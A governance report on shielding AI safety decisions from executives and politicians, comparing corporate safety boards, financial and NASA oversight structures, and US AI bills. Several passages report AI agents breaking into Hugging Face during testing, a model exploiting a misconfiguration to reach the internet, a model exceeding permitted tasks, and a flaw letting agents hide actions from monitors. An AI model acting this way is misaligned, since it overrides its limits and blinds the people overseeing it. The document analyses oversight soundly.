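Nobody appears to have documented a British minister changing a UK AISI test result or blocking a report. That is encouraging, but Mint's column noted that the institute's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and outsiders can't know how many reports go unpublished. The clearest political interference with its tests came from the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The effect of that request is uncertain, because Mythos 5.1 came out three weeks before reporters learned of the request, and Anthropic may have restricted the model for its own security reasons.

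There is no well-known case of a commissioner altering an AI Office evaluation or enforcement decision either, but the office has had its full enforcement powers only since August 2026, so few cases could have tested it. The Commission's competition officials, who have a longer history, were about to fine Google over its advertising business in September 2025 when the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, according to Reuters, because the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened to retaliate. A decision to withdraw an American AI model from the European market would give the trade commissioner much the same reason to object.

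## Can safety decisions inside an AI company be insulated from its chief executive?

A company can give a safety committee the final word on a release without the constitutional difficulties that Congress faces. OpenAI has gone furthest by letting a committee of its nonprofit parent halt a release that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wants. At Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, management makes the final decision on releases. At all four companies, it is less settled who can stop a training run, and in 2026 that decision proved more urgent than whether to release a model.

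### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews each new model's risks and recommends what to do. The group can't stop anything itself, and its guidance goes to the company's leaders "for final decisions" (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

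The board committee was weak at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, Altman was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. He later left the committee, and in September OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

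A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected. To avoid that, OpenAI made a series of promises, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out:

- The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
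- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The safety committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

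California's attorney general can enforce the agreement in a San Francisco court. OpenAI must give him advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need his consent.

The agreement named Kolter as chair but did not protect him from removal. The nonprofit's board could replace him, and in September 2026 everyone else on that board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, found that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had until late October to do so, under a condition that Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also described. The two directors OpenAI added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

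The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. In an interview for The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever held up a release. In May 2026, however, he had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. His testimony is evidence that the committee affects releases. But nobody outside knows which models it delayed or for how long, and a delay that Altman was happy to accept wouldn't show that the committee could overrule him.

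Anthropic's safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust has no vote on decisions about individual models. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a senior employee called the "responsible scaling officer" have been responsible for those decisions.

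At Google DeepMind, internal councils run by senior executives review dangerous models. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure that would have given them more control over powerful AI, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Under Meta's framework, senior managers make the safety decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, controls about 61% of shareholder votes, so no director can stay on the board against his wishes.

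| Developer | Who can stop a release | Who chooses and removes them | Who outside can enforce the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Management, or the nonprofit's safety committee | The nonprofit's board | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The board, most of which the Trust can elect | Some long-standing shareholders can enforce the Trust's terms |
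| Google DeepMind | Internal councils and executives | Google's management, under Alphabet's board | Nobody |
| Meta | Senior executives | Zuckerberg, in effect | Nobody |

California can also fine any of these companies for breaking the safety framework it publishes under state law, though the company can rewrite that framework. OpenAI wrote a separate document for this law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which it "may solicit" advice from outside experts. Managers present material changes to Kolter's committee for oversight, but the document states no requirement that the committee approve them. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the document omits a promise in the Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model that reaches the highest risk level. California can therefore punish OpenAI for breaking the weaker set of promises, but enforcing the stronger set is left mostly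 to the company.

Meta has shown that a company can voluntarily bind itself to an outside body's decisions. In 2020 it created an Oversight Board, funded through a separate trust, and agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts. Meta kept control of general policy. When Zuckerberg ended American fact-checking in January 2025, the board complained that Meta had announced the change hastily. None of the four developers has given an outside body comparable authority over models.

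### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this without anyone else's permission. Within three days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and offered to hire them. Many of those employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was reinstated after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

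A law firm hired by the new board concluded that the previous board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the speed of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, partly disagreed, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board couldn't oversee safety well even before its attempt to remove him failed, because it relied on the chief executive to tell it what was happening.

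In Lohmann's terms, the directors had formal power but no audience to back it. They barely explained why they fired the chief executive, so employees and investors had little to weigh against the money they stood to lose. Firing him was also the most drastic step available to them. A board that can restrain a chief executive only by firing him puts the whole company at risk each time it does so. Kolter's committee can hold back one model for a month, which gives employees much less reason to revolt.

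Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traced the restructuring that produced the current arrangement to Altman's dismissal and return. The failed attempt to use the nonprofit's power therefore led to a narrower power that an attorney general can enforce.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise with a new Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would help nobody while rivals carried on.

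That is a serious argument, especially if a pause would leave the field to less careful developers. But the change also looks like the problem Kydland and Prescott described. The promise was easy to make in 2023, when such models seemed distant, and the company withdrew it when it might soon have become hard to keep. An outsider can't tell from the withdrawal alone whether Anthropic learned something about its competitors or found the promise inconvenient.

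Anthropic's management proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. The Trust was an insulated body, but the company only had to consult it, and the trustees could not veto the changes. They could have elected different directors over time, but no trustee is known to have objected publicly to the changes.

Anthropic could have required the trustees' consent to weaken the policy, or delayed any weakening by a year. Either would have made the 2023 promise more believable. But a delay might have forced Anthropic into a pause that its trustees thought pointless, so consent seems the better choice, provided the trustees publish their reasons for giving it.

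### Who stopped OpenAI's training?

OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models twice in the late summer of 2026. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again halted training of its most capable models. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. According to press reports, OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks during internal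 tests.

Altman announced the August pause himself and defended it by saying that models were improving faster than the company could be sure of their safety (EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*). A written rule also had some influence. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that an earlier Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, and its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards (first published in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). No public account credits the safety committee with either pause.

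It is less clear who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, mentioned the decision but described a process in which the Safety Advisory Group may review such judgements and the board committee oversees them. That description is consistent with almost anyone having made the decision.

These events are good evidence for leaving such decisions with the chief executive. A pause on this scale needed someone who could redirect hundreds of engineers at once and accept the consequences. Amelia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, told reporters that people would be unable to continue their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Altman could also approach rivals, and he raised the possibility of a joint voluntary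 pause at a staff meeting (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Four part-time committee members could not have redirected the engineers or approached rivals very well.

But the person who orders a pause can also end it. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level. Not For Private Gain objected that the company still hadn't updated its framework to specify what safeguards such a model needed. So OpenAI had to choose the safeguards at the same time as it judged whether they were good enough, with a finished model awaiting release.

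It is unclear whether the committee could have kept training stopped if Altman had wanted to resume. The California agreement fairly clearly lets the committee block a release over his objection. It also gives the committee oversight of "model development" and an approval right over safety decisions, but it mentions only releases when it describes a halt, and the contract that defines the approval right is not public. Altman and the committee appear to have agreed about the pauses, so the committee's power over training was not tested.

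People much further down the company made the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on 27 June but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the evaluations three days later, after a patch. There is no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and it isn't known whether anyone told it about the evaluations. If no one did, its members could hardly have stopped them, however well protected they were.

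OpenAI has since introduced a rule that may do more to protect these early decisions. Help Net Security reported that automated monitors flag worrying behaviour, and the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A junior engineer no longer has to persuade anyone that a model is dangerous before stopping it, but the chief executive can still change the rule or replace the people who apply it.

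In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company placed the safety department under Glaese, who also has responsibilities in research. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, OpenAI's stated reason was to give safety engineers an earlier say in how it designs and launches models. The White House offered much the same argument for moving CAISI's officials closer. Both arguments are weak in the same way, because people with more influence over a launch may also find it harder to oppose one. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team that month, though OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

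### Officials whom a company can't easily dismiss

European banks must have a head of risk whom the chief executive can't remove alone. Under a 2013 EU directive, the supervisory side of the board must approve the dismissal in advance, and the head of risk can take a concern straight to those directors. Bank supervisors enforce the rule.

Insulation is meant to stop a chief executive from removing the person responsible for objecting, and a British case shows how easily that could happen. Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the bank HBOS, warned in 2004 that it was growing too fast. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him that year and replaced him with a manager from the sales side. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008. An accounting firm hired by the bank had rejected Moore's claim that he lost his job for raising concerns, so the case doesn't prove Crosby's motive.

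Some evidence suggests that the reporting line matters. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared American banks during the 2007–2008 crisis and found smaller losses for shareholders where the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength and independence of risk management at large American banks and found that those with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may simply have been more willing to appoint strong risk officers, so the structure may explain only part of the difference. Neither study isolates the effect of protection from dismissal. Such protection also doesn't help when the post is vacant, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank for much of the year before the bank failed.

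EU data protection law requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint a data protection officer. The organisation may not instruct the officer on how to carry out those duties, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. Germany goes further and allows dismissal only for serious cause. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted the German rule in the case of an officer whose company had dismissed her during a reorganisation. A similar rule would be useful for an AI safety chief, because a company could otherwise remove an inconvenient official by reorganising the department.

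The officer can only advise, however, and cannot veto a decision. There is little systematic evidence on how often the advice changes one. The job is a good model for a head of AI testing, whom nobody should be able to instruct on what to find, even if someone else decides whether to release the system.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting fraud at Enron, protects the outside auditor of a listed company by requiring an audit committee of independent directors to hire, pay and oversee it. Managers may not mislead the auditor, and the committee must have a way for employees to complain anonymously and money to hire its own advisers. Companies that do not comply can lose their stock-exchange listing.

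Enron had an audit committee chaired by a retired accounting professor. But its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the company in 2000 for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other services, so it had a lot to lose by annoying the managers. Research on independent committees is mixed. April Klein found in 2002 that companies with more independent audit committees showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Roberta Romano's 2005 review of the wider literature concluded that most studies found no benefit from making every member independent. Who controls money and information may matter more than whether members are formally independent, which is discouraging for a committee like OpenAI's that has no known staff.

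A developer could combine these protections without waiting for a new law. OpenAI, for example, could agree not to dismiss its head of testing without the safety committee's consent, forbid managers from editing the test results, and let the committee pay for its own engineers. If it put those terms in its agreement with California, Altman couldn't withdraw them on his own.

### NASA's separate line of engineers

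The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold because they feared the boosters' rubber seals would fail. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then approved the launch. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died. The senior NASA officials who gave the final order did not know about the argument.

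Seventeen years later, foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during its launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers dropped the request, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. Accident investigators concluded that the people responsible for the schedule and budget had too much control over technical decisions. They proposed a separate technical authority with its own funding and the sole power to waive safety requirements.

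NASA adopted a modified version. Engineering and safety officials now have a line of authority and funding separate from project managers, and they can take a disagreement up to the head of the agency. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded that the shuttle *Discovery* wasn't ready to fly, because foam could still break off. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials chose not to appeal, for the same reason, and the flight ended safely.

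The separate authority didn't change that launch date, but it changed who knew about the objection and who took responsibility for rejecting it. The safe landing doesn't prove Griffin right, since shuttles had also landed safely with damaged seals before *Challenger*. In 2024 NASA chose to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station empty, although Boeing thought it safe for the two astronauts who had flown up in it. NASA's leaders cited the shuttle disasters when they explained the choice. It is hard to say how much the formal structure influenced that decision and how much the memory of the 14 deaths in those disasters did.

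NASA's arrangement would fit an AI company fairly well. A technical authority can refuse a waiver until managers prove that a launch is safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. An AI developer could apply the same rule to its test requirements and let the chief executive grant a waiver only in writing, with a copy to the board committee. The chief executive would keep the final say on waivers, but the committee would learn of the dispute in time to halt the release.

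### The accord's auditor and the embedded evaluators

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 borrowed parts of these arrangements. Its six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord fits on one page, is voluntary, and leaves any legislation for later.

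Under the accord, the committee oversees the internal team and the auditor. The published terms don't give it the power to stop a release, so OpenAI's existing committee, which has that power, is already stronger. At Meta, directors with no other tie to the company would still need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their seats. Anthropic could make its committee more independent than the accord requires by filling it with directors elected by the Trust.

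The auditor would check whether a company's controls and monitoring work. An audit could catch a monitoring system that was not running, and OpenAI has admitted that one of its systems did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without judging whether the model is safe to sell. The accord also lacks the rules that partly protect financial auditors. Managers could choose the auditor and negotiate the fee, and withholding information would break no law specific to AI audits. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring warned that this might raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

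In September Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In a pilot review earlier in the year, outside evaluators from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified the fixes.

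The reviewers found a fault that OpenAI's own staff had missed or left in place, which is better evidence of usefulness than there is yet for the accord. But they needed the company's permission to get access, and would need it again to check the repairs. A chief executive who disliked their conclusions could narrow their access or decline to renew the arrangement, much as the White House could tell CAISI to stop publishing. OpenAI could make that harder by signing a multiyear contract that let the reviewers publish after a fixed delay and report directly to Kolter's committee, so that the committee got information that hadn't passed through Altman first.

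## How much insulation would the current proposals give?

Most of the AI bills before Congress would give federal officials more power over developers without making those officials harder for the president to direct. The proposals that would limit executive direction rely mainly on judges, private auditors or state governments. Several are still drafts or outlines, so their final terms may change.

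### A statute for the evaluator

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June, would give CAISI a legal basis. The text published by House Science Committee Republicans (2026) requires the Commerce secretary to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days. A president could then no longer close the centre simply by ordering it. Transformer reported that the centre would otherwise do much the same work as CAISI does now, with $20 million, the most a House budget ceiling allowed.

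The secretary would act through the head of NIST, and the president can dismiss both. The White House could replace the centre's director as quickly as it replaced Collin Burns and tell the next one what to publish. Moving the whole centre to the White House would take an act of Congress, but the White House could still hire the centre's officials or give them instructions.

The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety testing. A move might reduce pressure from industry, but each of those departments is also led by a secretary the president can dismiss.

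In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The Commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Trahan's office. Transformer reports that the draft would also take CAISI out of NIST, authorise $100 million for it and let it license private companies to audit frontier developers. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

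A president can't fire a private auditor, so under this draft he would no longer control everyone who examines a model. He could still have CAISI's director threaten to withdraw an auditor's licence, and an auditor without a licence would lose its clients. Congress could guard against that by listing the grounds for withdrawing a licence and letting auditors appeal to a court.

The two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It gives the main powers to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the Commerce secretary would also appoint. This official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the position. That leaves little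 room for a fixed term or required qualifications. Protection from removal would be legally risky anyway, because the official would make policy.

### Who could order a halt?

Three House proposals would give power over dangerous models to officials in the executive branch. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to let the NSA examine powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to do so, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations first.

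This bill would make the NSA the main reviewer by law. In the year before it, security officials had already gained influence as CAISI lost it. The NSA has expertise and access to classified information, but it publishes little, and the president can dismiss its director, as Trump did in April 2025. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others. The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction,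 because the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, they promised mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. They also promised due process, but didn't name the official who would hold the emergency authority. If due process means written reasons and a prompt hearing, Anthropic would have been in a much better position in June, when it had a private letter from Howard Lutnick.

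Anthropic's draft bill would take the decision to halt a model away from the executive branch. Politico reported its terms in October, and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* summarised them. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators under the Commerce Department would assess the danger, and Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model.

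Only impeachment can remove a federal judge, and Congress can't give any executive official that much protection. If the bill also covered export controls, Lutnick couldn't have taken Fable offline just by signing a letter. He would have needed evidence that Amazon's jailbreak threatened 50 people or $1 billion, and he would probably have failed if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak was right. Such a rule therefore benefits Anthropic.

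However, a judge can rule only on a case that someone brings, and under this draft only Commerce could bring one. A president who wanted a dangerous model to stay on sale could tell the secretary not to go to court. The draft would therefore protect developers from an unjustified halt much better than it would protect the public from an unjustified refusal to act. Congress already lets state attorneys general enforce several federal consumer laws and could let them bring these cases too.

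On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a wider outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that it included government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. A fixed waiting period gives some insulation by itself, because it applies even if no official is willing to confront a developer, and a president can't shorten it unless the law allows waivers.

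### A department, a commission or a clearinghouse

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and would pause advanced development until the department has written safety rules. Developers would then need to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. A new board would give technical advice.

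The president could dismiss the department's secretary at any time, and the secretary would have far more power than anyone at CAISI. But the bill's pause would stay in place until the department acted, so a president couldn't help developers by doing nothing. The president would have to appoint someone to write permissive rules, which courts could review.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed an authority that would charter AI companies and fund itself through fees. A council of state attorneys general from both parties would advise it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The president couldn't dismiss those advisers, so they could warn the public if he interfered. Congress itself would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. If it did so by passing laws, each charter would need the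 president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, giving him a say over every leading developer.

Sunstein prefers a five-member commission, and Representative Ro Khanna has also proposed an independent commission. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss either commission's members if it regulated companies. Sunstein's commission might still have to publish an unclassified report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. It could issue emergency orders, which courts would probably review. Its members would also decide by vote, which usually leaves a clearer record than a phone call.

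The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also starts from *Slaughter*. Because the decision weakened independent agencies, the paper proposes relying on private auditors overseen by a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and collect fees from companies that opted in. A president couldn't fire an auditor, but he could press the clearinghouse to assign a more lenient one. Assigning qualified firms at random would prevent that.

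### State laws

A president cannot dismiss the state officials who enforce state AI laws. California's frontier law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the state's attorney general enforces it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) sets out the dates.

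California has also passed two laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that they would require independent testing throughout training and deployment. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to build new AI models and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so the state could enforce a shutdown order fairly easily.

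But a governor can interfere too. Newsom leaves office in January, and a later governor could press an appointed official to ignore a finding or to shut down an unpopular company's model. California's attorney general is harder to direct because voters elect that official separately.

The federal government could also try to keep state auditors from seeing new models, as it did with UK AISI in September. A state that requires audits by law can punish a developer for refusing one, which Britain could not do. But no state can stop the Commerce Department from restricting a model.

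The larger threat to state laws is pre-emption, under which a valid federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some of these laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

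Congress clearly has the authority to override state AI laws. The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

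Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thought its pre-emption of state law made it harmful on balance. The exchange looks especially poor for insulation, because federal officials whom the president can dismiss would replace state officials outside his control.

Trahan changed her position in November. Under her new summary, the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. Congress would still have to choose who decides which laws those are. If it chose the under secretary, the president would have influence over state safety laws as well as federal ones, so a court would be a better choice.

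Technology companies want a single national rulebook and reasonably object to the cost of satisfying several states' auditors. Their trade group, CCIA, estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. States could cut much of the cost to companies by accepting one another's audits.

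### The proposals against the events of 2026

The table applies each proposal to four actions the White House or the Commerce Department reportedly took in 2026. "Prevent" means the proposal would legally block the action, and "delay" means officials would need an extra step. "Expose" means officials could act but would probably have to do so openly, and "permit" means no known term of the proposal would stop them.

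| Proposal | Director removed | Reports withheld | Decision moved to other officials | Restriction without published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Permit | Permit | Delay | Permit |
| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act | Permit | Permit | Delay | Permit |
| American AI Security Act | Permit | Permit | Delay | Permit |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Permit | Permit | Permit | Expose |
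| Anthropic's draft | Permit | Permit | Prevent | Prevent |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Permit | Permit | Delay | Expose |
| Sunstein's commission | Expose | Expose | Delay | Expose |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Delay | Delay | Permit | Permit |
| State laws, unless Congress overrides them | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent | Permit |

The ratings in the first column are weak mainly because of *Slaughter*. Sunstein's commission scores slightly better than the federal bills because a president who had publicly promised to dismiss members only for cause would have to break that promise to dismiss them for any other reason. The clearinghouse is rated "delay" because the president could influence private auditors only through its managers. The ratings for state laws cover only a state's own officials and decisions.

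Requiring a delay before a decision can be moved to another official gives modest protection, because White House staff can still tell the official named in the statute what to do. Anthropic's draft gives more protection because White House staff can't lawfully instruct a judge.

The gap in the second column is the easiest for Congress to fix. None of the federal bills is known to contain a duty to publish that would have stopped the order silencing CAISI in June. A short publication clause in the AI Security and Innovation Act would supply one.

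### Would a regulator block progress?

An agency that must approve every model could delay useful ones for years, much as critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with reactors. Sunstein would have his commission weigh costs against benefits when it makes rules. Gottheimer's bill would limit delays by setting a deadline, after which the developer could go ahead.

But a president could help a favoured developer by keeping the NSA's review team understaffed until the 60 days ran out. Congress could allow automatic release only if an accredited private auditor had already approved the model. A slow agency then couldn't hold up the developer indefinitely, and the model would still be tested before release.

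Anthropic's draft limits obstruction by setting a high threshold of harm. Its figure is $1 billion, which a cyberattack can exceed. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion in damage. It would be harder to prove before an attack that the danger was imminent, because a test might show that a model could break into hospital computers but not that anyone was about to use it that way.

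### Who should pay the evaluators?

Truthout objected that Anthropic's draft might let developers pay the evaluators' salaries. Evaluators who depend on a company for their income have a reason to please it. The usual reply is that taxpayers shouldn't pay to test the products of some of the world's richest companies, and that funding from Congress gives politicians influence over the evaluators instead.

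An experiment in India suggests that developers can pay for audits as long as they don't choose the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, where each plant normally hired and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

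The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much each one helped. A smokestack reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model. Still, the results support the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse over letting developers hire their own auditors. The clearinghouse's main weakness is that its fees are optional, so a developer that wanted a friendly auditor might stay out.

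Gottheimer raises a different objection, that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That seems right for some biological and military risks, but it doesn't apply to most ordinary tests of safeguards, which outside researchers already carry out.

### Are courts too slow or too lenient?

Officials took Fable offline about a day after Amazon's warning, while Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon have lasted most of a year. But a federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, before the case is decided and, in an emergency, before hearing from the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, which would give evaluators time to test a model properly. Anthropic's draft would work much better in a crisis if it expressly allowed such orders on less evidence than a permanent halt requires.

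Judges may also defer too much to the government. The secret court that approves intelligence surveillance refused about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Officials often revised or withdrew weak applications first, so the figure exaggerates how lenient the court was. The court also usually heard only from the government, whereas an AI developer would send lawyers and engineers to contest a halt.

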